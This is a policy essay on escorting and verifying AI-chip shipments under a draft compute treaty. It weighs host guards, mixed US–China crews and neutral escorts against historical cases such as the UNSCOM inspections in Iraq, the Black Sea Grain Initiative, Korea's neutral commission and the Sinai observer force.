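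The same day, the Security Council accused Iraq of a "flagrant violation" of the ceasefire resolution, warned of serious consequences if this happened again, and sent a high-level mission to Baghdad. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar condemned Iraq's conduct but said it did not justify military action. By 5 July, Iraq had promised inspectors immediate access to sites and the right to stop and search moving vehicles, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology. The chronology also records the later seizure of the calutron equipment.

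Witnesses succeeded in this case because the photographs gave the Council something definite to act on, and within a week Iraq had conceded in writing the power that Kay's team had lacked. But Iraq had just lost a war, was under sanctions, and had no protector among the Council's permanent members. Even so, its cooperation did not last. According to the United Nations chronology, Iraq blocked an inspection team on 6 September because the team planned to use helicopters, and Iraqi officials confiscated documents from nuclear inspectors later that month. A Washington Institute review of the following years describes the Council as divided and "progressively more timid" in its response to Iraqi obstruction.

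Chips would be harder to identify in photographs than calutron parts, which are big and unusual enough for an expert to recognise on the back of a truck. A crate of servers looks like any other crate, so photographs would prove something only alongside serial numbers and intact seals. But Kay's team was trying to inspect a site from outside, whereas witnesses on a chip shipment would have been with the load since it was packed. The host would have to remove them before it could hide anything, and removing them would itself be a breach.

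### Iran's uranium

In Iran, inspectors have lost track of the enriched uranium. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. After the bombing, Iran barred inspectors from the sites. Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes* reports that by the time a second war began in February 2026, the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what material exists and where it has been.

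The United States wants Iran's enriched uranium removed from the country. In April 2026 President Trump said that Iran had agreed to let Americans and Iranians collect the material jointly, without US troops. Iran's foreign ministry denied this, and its spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, called enriched uranium "as sacred to us as Iranian soil" (Republic World, *‘Will Not Be Moved Under Any Circumstances’*).

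American planners worked on plans to secure Iran's uranium with and without Iran's consent. In May, General Dan Caine, the top US officer, flew to Florida for a briefing on sending ground troops to seize it. Trump put the operation on hold after advisers warned him of severe Iranian retaliation (Bertrand and Cohen, 2026, *US military rushed to prepare ground mission to capture Iran’s uranium*). CBS News' *U.S. military making plans to secure Iran's nuclear materials* (2026) describes the plan with Iran's consent, in which US forces would help secure the material if the two governments reached a deal.

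They signed a memorandum in June that left the nuclear issues for later talks. On 11 November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would not remove "a single atom" of enriched material and had told Moscow so (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 2026). He says Iran needs the uranium for nuclear-powered ships and submarines (Tehran Times, *Iran’s Big ‘NO’ to Transfer of Enriched Nuclear Material*). The day after RFE/RL's report, Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal. By early December he was putting off any decision on Iran until January (IBTimes UK, *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January*).

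Iran dislikes foreign guards, but it also doesn't want to give up the uranium, so no choice of escort can solve the problem. It has even refused to send the uranium to Russia, a friendly state often suggested as a destination. Most chip shipments would be easier for a host to accept, because the chips would move between sites in the same country and their owners could keep using them. A government that had to send its chips abroad because it was leaving the treaty might well react as Iran has.

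The host state might prefer to disable the chips instead, which the draft also allows. After the June memorandum, Baghaei called sending the material abroad "unacceptable" but acknowledged that diluting it was one possibility under discussion, according to Republic World's *'Our Missiles Are Meant To Be Fired, Not Negotiated Over'*. Destroying chips on site would likewise avoid a shipment, although inspectors would still have to come and watch.

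Meanwhile Iran may be moving the uranium under its own guard. On 13 November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran is thought to store it. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that the agency fears Iran is moving part of the stock to a nearby enrichment plant, which inspectors have never visited. But the vehicles could also be carrying food for the workers, and satellite images can't show what is inside them. JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium* quotes a report in which the IAEA could not give the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts".

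A chip treaty would start in better conditions, between governments that had chosen to sign it and were not attacking each other. Inspectors who lost track of chips could also recount them by serial number if the host produced them. If the host did not, the inspectors would be in much the same position as the IAEA.

### When a witness is enough

Supporters of host guards can reply that foreign witnesses, like the observers in the MIRI draft, make up for the weakness. A host would find witnesses much easier to accept than foreign soldiers. The arrangement can work if the witnesses' report reaches other governments in time for them to act and those governments care enough to do so.

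The time available to discover and respond to a theft depends on how many chips are missing. The table uses the draft's training limit and assumes the worst case, in which the stolen chips are already running. In the third column, the host takes all the time the draft allows for answering a complaint. In the last column, inspectors discover the loss 30 days late.

| Stolen H100s | Days to the training limit | Days left after 6.5 days of complaint procedure | Days left if discovered after 30 days |
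|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 487 | 481 | 457 |
| 100 | 117 | 110 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 | 5.2 | None |

If three servers go missing, a monthly count would be fast enough, provided somebody adds up the small losses from many shipments. The loss of a full load has to be reported the same day. Other governments should treat silence as a warning and start asking questions as soon as the signal has been gone for longer than it would be in the route's tunnels. The host's guards also need a standing order not to separate the witnesses from the crates, even if they say it is for the witnesses' safety, unless the lorries stop and the seals stay in view.

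The IAEA works on similar reasoning. It estimates how quickly a state could turn each kind of material into part of a bomb, and its guidance calls for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium. By November 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stock for about 17 months. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, had warned in January that the standoff "cannot go on forever" (Israel National News, *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point*), and in September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, World Israel News). Governments had plenty of warning, but sanctions, diplomacy and a second war had still not got the inspectors back into the bombed sites.

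If the host were the United States or China, other states would have even less leverage. The CTB could refuse to approve the next transfer until the missing chips turned up, but that would leave more chips outside monitored facilities, which a cheating host might want. An automatic penalty would be better because it would not need the accused state's vote each time. The host would have to return every chip missing on arrival and disable a fixed number of its declared chips for each one.

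How large that penalty must be depends on how often the witnesses catch a theft. If they catch a share *p* of thefts, and the host loses *k* declared chips for each stolen chip they find, the host can expect to lose more chips than it gains by cheating when *k* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. That means *k* must be more than one if the witnesses catch half of thefts, and more than four if they catch one in five. These are minimum figures, because they assume that a hidden chip is worth no more to the host than a declared one, and a government planning a secret training run would value a hidden chip far more. A government could also refuse to surrender the declared chips. It would then be breaking the treaty openly, and its rival would have to decide whether to keep disarming.

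## Can rival states guard the same shipment together?

If a host state might steal from its own convoys, one safeguard is to put its rival's people on the lorries. Each state then relies on its own members of the mixed crew to report cheating by the other. For a shipment in China, Washington would have to trust only the Americans on board, whom it chose and trained, and not Chinese guards, a neutral country or an international agency. Beijing would rely on Chinese crew members in the same way for shipments in the United States.

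The MIRI draft already uses this idea for facilities. Under Article IV, a training run above 10^22 operations, about a week's work for 16 H100s, cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve it in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. The rule covers every member state, so a laboratory in Brazil would need both signatures too. Scher and colleagues also want the two governments to run parallel verification efforts, which they think would give each the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible. They evidently favour rivals working together where the stakes are high, although for chip transfers they give inspectors only a chance to observe.

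Mixed crews reassure the two rivals more than they reassure other states. If American witnesses report a theft and their Chinese colleagues deny it, a third country such as India has no particular reason to believe either. Washington might even invent a theft to justify a strike under Article XII. Both sides should therefore sign the same chip count at departure and arrival, and keep their own photographs, so that any later accusation has to be consistent with a record they both accepted at the time.

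### Drivers, keys and the right to stop

The host should probably provide the drivers, because its drivers know the roads and hold the right licences. But whoever drives decides where the lorry goes, so the rival needs its own tracker, as well as a witness in each cab or in a car directly behind.

Each container could have two locks, with each crew holding the key to one, so that neither could open it alone. Each side would also fit seals made in its own country, because a state can most easily forge the seals it supplies. Somebody has to be able to cut the locks in a fire, but a small fire would then make a good excuse for opening the crates. The rules could let the host cut the locks in an emergency, but require both crews to stay within sight of the load and recount it at the next stop.

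The host's officer would command in an emergency, but both crew leaders would have to sign any change of route or custody. The parties could arm both crews, only the host's, or neither.

The hardest choice is whether to let either side stop the convoy on its own. A crew without that power could only watch if a crate were removed, but a crew that had it could use a pretext to strand $31 million of chips at the roadside. A compromise would allow each crew one halt of up to two hours, with written reasons, at a depot that both sides have already inspected. If they still disagreed, the lorry would continue to its destination, where the chips would stay sealed in a guarded building until both crews had counted them.

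### What a second crew adds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two crews would miss or hide one diversion in ten and would halt one trip in twenty without good cause. If the crews fail independently, both would miss or hide the same diversion only once in a hundred times (0.1 × 0.1). But either crew can halt a trip, so the chance of a needless halt rises from 5 per cent with one crew to 9.75 per cent with two (1 − 0.95 × 0.95), or from 20 trips in 400 to 39.

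However, if the host government ordered the theft, its crew is not independent. The crew will hide the diversion every time, and only the rival's crew can catch it. The table separates thefts ordered by the host government from those that were not.

| Arrangement | Ordinary thefts missed | Host-ordered thefts missed | Trips halted needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host crew alone | 10% | 100% | 5% |
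| Both crews, either may halt | 1% | 10% | 9.75% |
| Both crews, both must agree to halt | 19% | 100% | 0.25% |

Requiring both crews to agree before halting a shipment almost eliminates needless halts, but it lets a cheating host block a halt that would expose it. In a third country such as Brazil, the American and Chinese crews would both be independent of the host, so they might come close to missing only one host-ordered theft in a hundred. That would not hold if the host were a close ally of either power.

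Even honest crews can fail together. Suppose each crew misses 10 per cent of diversions, and half of those misses come from a single trick that fools both crews, such as fixing valid labels to dead chips. That trick gets 5 per cent of diversions past both crews, and independent mistakes raise the total to about 5.3 per cent. Adding the second crew therefore roughly halves the risk, whereas it would cut the risk by nine-tenths if all the crews' mistakes were independent. A thief who knew about the trick would use it every time, and the second crew would then add no protection.

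It would help if the crews used different methods. One could check labels and seals while the other tested the speed of randomly chosen servers. If three of the 125 servers in the reference shipment held dead chips, testing 20 would find at least one of them about 41 per cent of the time. Raising that to 90 per cent would take 67 tests. That is a lot of work for a loading bay, so technicians might do most of the testing at the receiving facility before the host's crew left.

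### Four armies in one car

After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union divided Vienna into sectors but governed the inner city together. Patrick Garland (2015), a retired US Army master sergeant, describes their joint patrols in the bulletin *Military Police*. The patrols began on 5 August 1945 with one American, one British and one Soviet military policeman in a jeep. French police joined in September, making four men to a car. From early afternoon until 1 a.m., one patrol worked in each power's sector while a fifth stood by at headquarters. The patrols handled traffic offences by Allied vehicles and trouble between soldiers of different armies.

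The patrols lasted through the Berlin blockade and the Korean War, until the occupying armies left in September 1955. A student reporter who visited in 1951 found that the American always drove while the Russian sat silently in the back (The Harvard Crimson's *Tense Fear Stalks Vienna*). Such silence would hardly matter on a chip shipment, since a witness can count crates without talking to anybody.

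The patrols' job was fairly easy to share, because no government gained much from letting its drunken soldiers fight. The rivals even cooperated after a shooting in June 1946, when two American military policemen were wounded trying to stop a stolen jeep carrying three Russian soldiers. Soviet investigators worked on the case with the Americans from the beginning, according to The Evening Star's *Solution of 2 Yanks’ shooting near in U.S.-Russian probe* (1946).

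Joint control of Vienna did much less to restrain a government that wanted to break the rules. In August 1948 a British correspondent watched Soviet officers drag a civilian into a car at the edge of the international zone while Austrian police, who had orders not to interfere, took down its number (Otago Daily Times' *Russians Kidnapping Austrians with Ease In Heart of Vienna* (1948)). Two months earlier, six Russian soldiers had walked into the Vienna police headquarters and freed two arrested comrades from a British patrol at pistol point (Wanganui Chronicle's *Russians Force British Patrol At Gun Point To Free Arrested Soldiers* (1948)). Neither report mentions a four-power patrol, but a mixed crew on a chip lorry would have the same trouble restraining a host that had decided to take the cargo.

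Vienna also shows why the crews' powers have to be settled before the first trip. The American chargé, Yost (1948), reported in *The Chargé in Austria (Yost) to the Secretary of State* that the four powers had failed, in about a dozen discussions, to agree on a resolution limiting Allied police authority over Austrians. When American military police took a woman from a Soviet car in April 1948, Soviet authorities threatened to end all cooperation with the Americans in Austria unless Washington punished those responsible (*Russians Threaten Breach with U.S. Forces in Austria*).

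### Grain ships in the Black Sea

Russia and Ukraine inspected the same ships while they were at war. Under the Black Sea Grain Initiative of July 2022, merchant ships could carry grain from three Ukrainian ports if they stopped for inspection in Turkish waters. Officials from Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN ran the scheme from a Joint Coordination Centre in Istanbul. The Centre's *Inspection of first commercial vessel under the Black Sea Grain Initiative completed* (2022) describes a civilian team from all four parties boarding the *Razoni* on 3 August. The team checked the ship's crew and its cargo of more than 26,000 tons, and cleared it for Lebanon the same day.

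The design kept the two armed forces apart. Ukraine retained full control of its ports, and Russian ships could not escort Ukrainian vessels (UkrAgroConsult's *The grain treaty will be valid for 120 days*). The *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports* required military ships, aircraft and drones to keep a set distance from the shipping corridor (PA-X Peace Agreements Database). Russian and Ukrainian inspectors met on the ships in a country that was not fighting.

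Grain exports under the scheme had reached 32.8 million tonnes by mid-July 2023, according to an operational update from the UN (2023), but inspections became a bottleneck. In the table, the cargo figures come from the UN and the first two inspection rates from Daily Sabah.

| Month | Inspections a day | Cargo exported (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 10.6 | 4.24 |
| January 2023 | 5.7 | 3.02 |
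| 1–14 July 2023 | Under 1 | 0.25 |

Even October's rate was too low. Lloyd's List reported that the centre had gone from two inspection teams to four, but that it needed 25 inspections a day to avoid a backlog. Each ship needed two inspections, one inbound and one outbound. On one Monday that autumn, 97 loaded ships were waiting, one of them for 35 days (gCaptain's *Ukraine grain backlog prompts call for faster ship inspections*).

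Ukraine accused Russia of causing the delays on purpose. In the spring of 2023 it said that Moscow was refusing to register or inspect ships. The UN confirmed that there had been no inspections for two days (UkrAgroConsult's *UN says no grain ships inspected for 2 days*), but this does not establish the motive. The inspection rates offer some further evidence. Based on figures in *Joint Coordination Centre for the Black Sea Grain Initiative*, four teams in October each managed about 2.8 inspections a day, while three teams in January each managed about 1.8. A shortage of teams cannot explain the drop in inspections per team, though winter weather and larger ships might explain some of it.

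The evidence of deliberate obstruction is stronger at Pivdennyi, one of the three ports. Russia used its veto over inspections to bargain for the reopening of an ammonia pipeline that ended there. It restricted registrations for ships going to the port, and in June 2023 no ship left Pivdennyi under the scheme.

Shippers adapted by using bigger vessels. Judging by the UN's monthly figures, the average load rose from about 24,000 tonnes in October to 45,000 in March, when exports recovered to 3.9 million tonnes. Chip owners facing a queue for mixed crews might likewise combine small loads. That would require fewer escorts but put more chips at risk on each trip.

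Russia could also leave. It suspended its participation on 29 October 2022 after a drone attack on its fleet at Sevastopol. The UN and Türkiye, with Ukraine's agreement, planned to continue with ten teams and inspect 40 ships in a day, nearly four times the usual rate. Russia returned within days. On 17 July 2023 it withdrew for good, complaining that other governments had not kept their promises about Russian food and fertiliser exports. Other inspectors could have done Russia's work, but they could not replace its promise not to attack the ships.

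A rival's incentive to delay a chip shipment would depend on whether the chips are old or new. In the grain trade, Russia competed with Ukraine and gained little from quick inspections. When China moves old chips into monitored buildings, the United States wants the job finished quickly, and China, as the host, is more likely to delay. New chips going from a factory to a data centre are closer to the grain case, because a rival might want them to arrive late. The draft gives transfers between member states a presumption of approval. A chip treaty could strengthen this by treating silence as consent after a deadline, and by letting the remaining witnesses proceed if one side fails to turn up.

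### When both crews carry guns

Arming both crews creates a danger that neither crew poses alone, because a scuffle over a lorry could become a clash between two states' armed forces. Suppose a host officer reaches for a crate, a foreign guard blocks him, and somebody draws a pistol. Each crew calls its own capital, so each government hears its own side's account first. The MIRI draft might make this worse, because one government could take the fight as evidence that the other was seizing chips for a secret project, and Article XII allows force against such projects.

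Armed guards from rival states have killed one another when less was at stake than a shipment of AI chips. In January 1946, three Soviet officers boarded an American military train as it crossed the Soviet zone of Austria. One of them later testified that an American sergeant, Shirley Dixon, pushed them out and then opened fire. A captain died and a lieutenant was seriously injured (Nuremberg.media's *US Tech Sergeant Stands Trial for Murder of Soviet Officer* (2021)). In May 1951, an American military policeman, Paul Gresens, challenged two Soviet soldiers who were acting suspiciously in Vienna's international district, and they shot him dead (American Battle Monuments Commission's *Paul J. Gresens*). Neither killing led to a war, which Washington and Moscow had strong reasons to avoid, as Washington and Beijing would.

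Those reasons were missing in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. A 1992 ceasefire created a joint peacekeeping force with Russian, Georgian and Ossetian battalions of up to 500 soldiers each, under a Russian commander. The force helped prevent a return to full-scale war for 16 years, although clashes became more frequent after 2004. On 7 August 2008 the Georgian members left the shared headquarters in Tskhinvali, the region's capital. That night the general commanding Georgia's peacekeepers announced on television that his government had decided to restore constitutional order in the region, and the Georgian army attacked.

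Georgia's attack hit the Russian peacekeepers' base, and Moscow cited their deaths when it sent its army into Georgia. An inquiry for the European Union, led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, concluded in 2009 that Georgia's attack had no legal justification. It also found that Russia could lawfully defend its peacekeepers if they were attacked, but that much of its campaign went far beyond this. The war grew out of a long territorial dispute and was not caused by the joint force. But the force's members sided with their governments, and Russia's contingent gave Moscow a legal argument for intervening.

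A chip crew would be tiny by comparison, and the United States and China would not be fighting over the road it used. But the political problem is similar, because a government that sends armed guards to defend something will find it hard to accept their defeat. Rival navies can reduce the risk of a clash by keeping to their own ships, as Russian, Chinese and Western crews did while escorting Syria's chemical weapons in 2014, but rival guards on a lorry would be within arm's reach of each other.

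### Rivals without weapons

A better arrangement is to let the host's police guard the lorries while unarmed witnesses from both sides watch the chips. Unarmed witnesses are less likely to start a fight, and the convoy loses little protection, since a few armed foreign guards would not stop the host government from seizing the cargo.

The United States and the Soviet Union had a long-running scheme of this kind during the Cold War. From 1947, each kept a small military liaison mission in the other's zone of Germany, whose members drove around observing the other's army. The work was sometimes dangerous. On 24 March 1985, a Soviet sentry shot and killed US Army Major Arthur Nicholson near a tank storage building in Ludwigslust, East Germany. Nicholson was unarmed and in uniform, and his vehicle had clearly marked plates, according to *The Last American Killed During the Cold War Was an Army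 Major* (2026).

The missions nevertheless continued until 1990. Nicholson was unarmed, so the Soviet Union could not plausibly claim that he had fired first, and no second armed unit was present to shoot back. He was looking at military equipment that the Soviet army wanted to hide. A chip witness would stay beside a declared cargo on an agreed route, and so should face less danger.

Staffing should also be manageable. If there were 400 shipments in 120 days and each occupied a crew for three days, including the counts, about ten would be under way at once. With two lorries per shipment and one witness per lorry on each of three shifts, each foreign government would need about 60 witnesses, plus reserves. Technicians for the speed tests would be extra and might well be harder to find.

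### What Washington and Beijing would refuse

The US government would almost certainly refuse to let armed Chinese personnel travel on American roads. A treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and a photograph of an armed Chinese officer at an Ohio petrol station could lose it. American officials would also want to keep Chinese witnesses out of military bases and nuclear weapons laboratories. American staff could bring chips from such sites to a loading yard outside the fence, where the joint count would begin, but China would then need another way to check that nothing had gone missing inside.

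Beijing would object just as strongly to armed Americans with immunity from Chinese courts, and would probably want to limit how closely any American could examine Chinese-designed chips. Washington would hesitate to send witnesses whom China could arrest as spies. Both governments might accept unarmed inspectors with limited immunity, whom the host country could expel but not put on trial.

American and Soviet inspectors accepted roughly these terms under the 1987 missile treaty. For 13 years, Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, and American inspectors lived beside a missile-assembly plant in Votkinsk. China has never signed a treaty like that with the United States, but it has let American export-control officers visit Chinese companies to see how they use American goods, with its Commerce Ministry arranging the visits.

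Those visits often faced long delays. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that it would put a company on a trade-restriction list if a foreign government delayed a check on it for 60 days, and that it could impose much tighter restrictions after another 60 days. By December, American officials had completed checks on some two dozen Chinese companies and taken them off the list. Automatic deadlines seem to have worked better than repeated requests, although China also had a reason to cooperate because its companies wanted the goods. A chip treaty could set similar deadlines for admitting witnesses, and Beijing would presumably insist that the deadlines apply to American delays as well.

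## Would escorts from a neutral state do better?

With neutral escorts, neither rival would have to accept the other's soldiers on its territory. American senators who would never accept armed Chinese officers in Ohio might accept Swiss or Uruguayan ones, and Chinese leaders might likewise accept neutral officers but not American ones on their own roads. Neutral escorts could also help if American and Chinese witnesses disagreed about a missing crate, because other governments might believe a crew with nothing to gain.

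Neutral troops can also arrive quickly, because a borrowed unit brings its own officers, radios and training. The UN General Assembly voted on 5 November 1956 to set up a force to separate the armies at Suez, and the first soldiers landed in Egypt ten days later. Ten simultaneous chip shipments, each guarded by three shifts of 12, would need 360 soldiers plus reserves. Plenty of armies could lend that many within the draft's 120 days, once the host had signed a status agreement.

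### Who counts as neutral?

For a chip escort, a neutral state is one that has no stake in where the chips end up and doesn't depend on either rival. This is stricter than the usual legal meaning, which is staying out of other countries' wars. The Korean War armistice, the *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (1953), used a looser test. It defined a nation as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea, so Poland qualified although it was a Soviet satellite.

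Probably no state passes the stricter test completely. The table gives five that might be asked.

| State | Military ties | Chips and AI plans | Trade with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | No alliance | Has a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips | Free-trade agreement since 2014 |
| Singapore | Hosts visiting US warships and aircraft | Regional hub for chip sales | China is its largest trading partner |
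| India | No alliance, but works with the US, Japan and Australia in the Quad | State programme offers start-ups and researchers tens of thousands of AI chips | Buys far more from China than it sells there |
| United Arab Emirates | Hosts US forces | Planning one of the world's largest AI campuses, with American chips | China is its largest non-oil trading partner |
| Uruguay | Belongs to the 1947 Rio defence pact with the US | Small AI sector | China is its largest export customer |

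Switzerland has the best legal claim to neutrality, but it depends on the US for chips. In January 2025 the US government announced a rule that would have capped Swiss purchases of advanced chips, then dropped it four months later. The United Arab Emirates also depends on American export licences, and its AI plans are a reason to want more hardware. India could resist pressure better than the others, but China might not trust Indian soldiers, since 20 of them died in a border clash with Chinese troops in 2020. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The case suggests that smugglers use Singapore and that its authorities act against them.

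Uruguay has the least use for the chips and long experience of lending soldiers, but it would find it hard to refuse a demand from Washington or Beijing. Heavy trade with China should not disqualify a state, because that would rule out most of the world. The treaty's parties should instead ask how quickly the United States or China could punish the state supplying the escorts for an unwelcome report.

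A state's neutrality can also lapse. Sweden, which served as a neutral in Korea, joined NATO in 2024, and Poland and the Czech Republic joined in 1999. The United States and China could agree on a list of states acceptable as lenders of escorts and review it every year, with either able to remove names. They could also choose escorts by route, since Beijing might accept Indian guards in Texas but not near China's disputed border with India.

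### Four neutral countries in Korea

The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission had to check that neither side in Korea was bringing in extra troops or weapons. Each army could replace a worn-out weapon with one of the same type, but only through five agreed ports of entry on its side of the line. The US-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the commission, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia.

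From 1953, ten inspection teams worked at the ports, and ten mobile teams stood by to investigate complaints elsewhere. Each team had at least four officers, half from each pair of countries. The army that controlled the territory supplied drivers and interpreters. The commission could act only when equal numbers from each pair were present, and it had no fifth member to break a tie.

The inspectors saw very little in the North. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) draws on Swiss and Swedish accounts of their work. Inspectors had to give two hours' notice and could not see original shipping documents. At Manpo they checked about four trains a week and always found exactly what North Korea had reported. In November 1953, a party of about 30 inspected a railway station at Sinuiju and found many boxes of apples. American officials believed aircraft and weapons were coming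 in by other routes.

Some of the commission's own members also obstructed it. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for a search of Uiju airfield, where it believed North Korea had hidden jet fighters smuggled in after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the team. When the team arrived, it found no containers holding fighters, and the base commander refused to show the flight log, which might have shown when the aircraft there had arrived. The Czechoslovaks wanted to report that the fighters had been there since the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not sign, so the commission sent no report.

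The southern side also obstructed inspections. From April 1954 it withheld original documents and required inspectors to apply before checking troop rotations. Around New Year 1955, South Korea's police chief encouraged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave, saying that he could not guarantee their safety.

Sweden told the UN in December 1954 that it might reconsider its role. In 1955 it recommended abolishing the commission, according to the newspaper article *Arms Inspection In Korea*. But the Swedes and Swiss didn't want to leave on American terms. By May 1956 they had decided to stay unless both sides agreed to their departure, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956). The American official Robert Murphy told allies that the two countries were unlikely to press the Communist side because they feared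 for their neutrality. A neutral escort that found crates missing in China or the United States would have the same reason to keep quiet.

On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced it was suspending inspections in the South, and between 9 and 12 June the teams withdrew to the demilitarised zone. The Command blamed northern violations and obstruction by the Polish and Czechoslovak members, and pointed out that the North had filed 162 reports on weapons while it had filed 1,969 itself. As Jonsson points out, the armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement, so the suspension was also a breach. Another motive was to bring newer weapons into South Korea. Murphy had assured allies that the United States was dealing only with the inspection teams, but in June 1957 the UN Command suspended the ban on new weapons as well.

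Chip escorts could read serial numbers instead of relying on the host's documents, but they would still miss chips the host never declared. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, thought effective control in Korea would have taken at least a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five.

The treaty's parties could avoid the commission's deadlock by having both rivals approve every state that lends escorts. The same armistice set up a second commission, for prisoners of war who refused to go home. It had the same four members plus India as chair, so a majority was always possible. India also sent more than 5,000 soldiers to guard about 23,000 prisoners. But South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, refused to let Indian troops enter his territory, so American helicopters had to fly them to the demilitarised zone. Escorts from a state acceptable to both rivals might still be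 unwelcome to a third country on the route.

### A killing at a roadblock

On 8 January 1993, during the siege of Sarajevo, a Bosnian Serb soldier shot dead Bosnia's deputy prime minister, Hakija Turajlic, inside a UN armoured vehicle. France, which was not a party to the war, had supplied the UN crew that was bringing him back from a meeting at the airport. The Washington Post (1993) reported that about 40 Serb soldiers with two tanks stopped the vehicle and its crew of three about 400 yards from the French-run UN command post. The Independent's *Message of a murder* gives the numbers as five French soldiers and more than 50 militiamen.

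The Serbs had no right to stop it, because both sides in the war had agreed that the UN controlled the road and that neither of them could set up roadblocks or search UN vehicles. The soldiers demanded to look inside, claiming that the UN was smuggling Turkish troops into the city. In a statement printed in The Independent's *Chronicle of a death in Sarajevo* (1993), the French defence minister, Pierre Joxe, said the soldiers had stopped the vehicle because a passenger lacked papers for free passage. A host that wanted to hold up a chip shipment could easily find a similar problem with the shipment's papers.

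A French colonel, Patrice Sartre, hurried to the roadblock and argued with the Serbs for about two hours. No reinforcements came, although hundreds of French troops were at the airport. At some point Sartre stood in front of the vehicle's open rear door. A Serb soldier pushed him aside and fired seven rounds over his shoulder. The French did not fire back. Sartre closed the door and rushed Turajlic to a UN clinic, but Turajlic was dead on arrival.

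General Philippe Morillon, who commanded the UN troops in Bosnia, said that "the rule of engagement is to return fire only to save life". The French could have shot the gunman as he attacked, but Morillon said they had no time. The rule as he described it would not have let them shoot their way through the roadblock or fire on soldiers who only wanted to look inside, so their best protection was to keep the door closed. The Washington Post (1993) reported that Morillon admitted the next day that his troops should have taken more precautions, but would not say who had made the mistakes.

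On 11 January the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, appointed a special commission (United Nations, *Secretary-General appoints Special Commission to investigate assassination of Deputy Prime Minister*, 1993). It concluded that one soldier had acted alone. Bosnia's UN ambassador, Muhamed Sacirbey, rejected this, arguing that several levels of the Serb leadership had been involved (Los Angeles Times, *Bosnians Reject Report on Assassination*). Morillon had also blamed the local Serb commander, because only he could have sent such a large force. The two views may be compatible, since a commander can order a roadblock without ordering a murder. But after a chip theft, a finding that one soldier acted alone would let the host government avoid most of the blame.

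The Bosnian government also wanted to question the escort. Days after the killing, UN officials had not decided whether to allow it, according to *U.N. Accused of Blocking Bosnian Slaying Probe*. A chip treaty should therefore require states that lend soldiers as escorts to let investigators from both rivals question them.

If the French had opened fire, several of them would probably have died, and France might have found itself fighting the Bosnian Serbs. They avoided that fight even though a government minister was in their vehicle. A state lending escorts would have even less reason to let its soldiers die for 125 servers that belong to somebody else. It would be safer to assume that a borrowed crew will give way to a larger force, and to limit the harm if it does. If the keys to the containers travelled separately, the crew could not open them under pressure. Reinforcements could also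 set out after 15 minutes at an unplanned stop, without waiting for anybody at the roadblock to ask for them.

### What worked in Sinai

The Multinational Force and Observers has monitored the peace between Egypt and Israel since April 1982, when Israel finished withdrawing from the Sinai peninsula. The two countries had expected the UN to do the job, but the Soviet Union was ready to veto a UN force, so they agreed in 1981 to create an independent one. Its soldiers and civilian observers staff checkpoints, run patrols, and count military units in the zones where the peace treaty limits them. They verify compliance at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either government asks.

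The UN troops who arrived so quickly in the same desert in 1956 left in 1967 because Egypt asked them to, and war broke out less than three weeks later. India and Yugoslavia, which supplied nearly half of the soldiers, had made clear that they would not keep their troops there against Egypt's wishes. In their 1979 peace treaty, Egypt and Israel therefore promised not to ask for the peacekeepers' withdrawal unless both agreed.

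The later force succeeded mainly because both governments wanted it. Egypt had recovered its territory and Israel had secured its southern border, so each stood to lose if the arrangement collapsed. In Korea, both sides wanted to rearm and treated the inspectors as an obstacle. The Serbs at the roadblock had promised to leave the UN's vehicles alone, but evidently saw little to lose by breaking the promise.

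The other reason is American support. President Carter promised in 1979 that if the UN failed to provide a force, the United States would make sure there was another one. The United States supplies the largest contingent, shares the main costs with Egypt and Israel, and gives both billions of dollars in military aid. If either government obstructed the observers, it would risk a quarrel with its main arms supplier. American support also means the force is not neutral by the test above, although its members have included Fiji, Colombia and Uruguay.

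No outside power could do the same for a shipment in the United States or China. Those two countries could do it together for a convoy in Brazil or Kenya, where a host that stopped the lorries would have to face both of them. The Sinai force also has an easier task because it looks for tanks, which are harder to hide than servers.

### Who commands, and who can leave

Soldiers lent by a neutral state would answer to both the treaty body, such as the CTB, and their own government. The treaty body would want to set the route and decide when a convoy stops. But their government pays them, can court-martial them and has to explain any deaths to the public at home, so in a crisis they would probably turn to it for orders.

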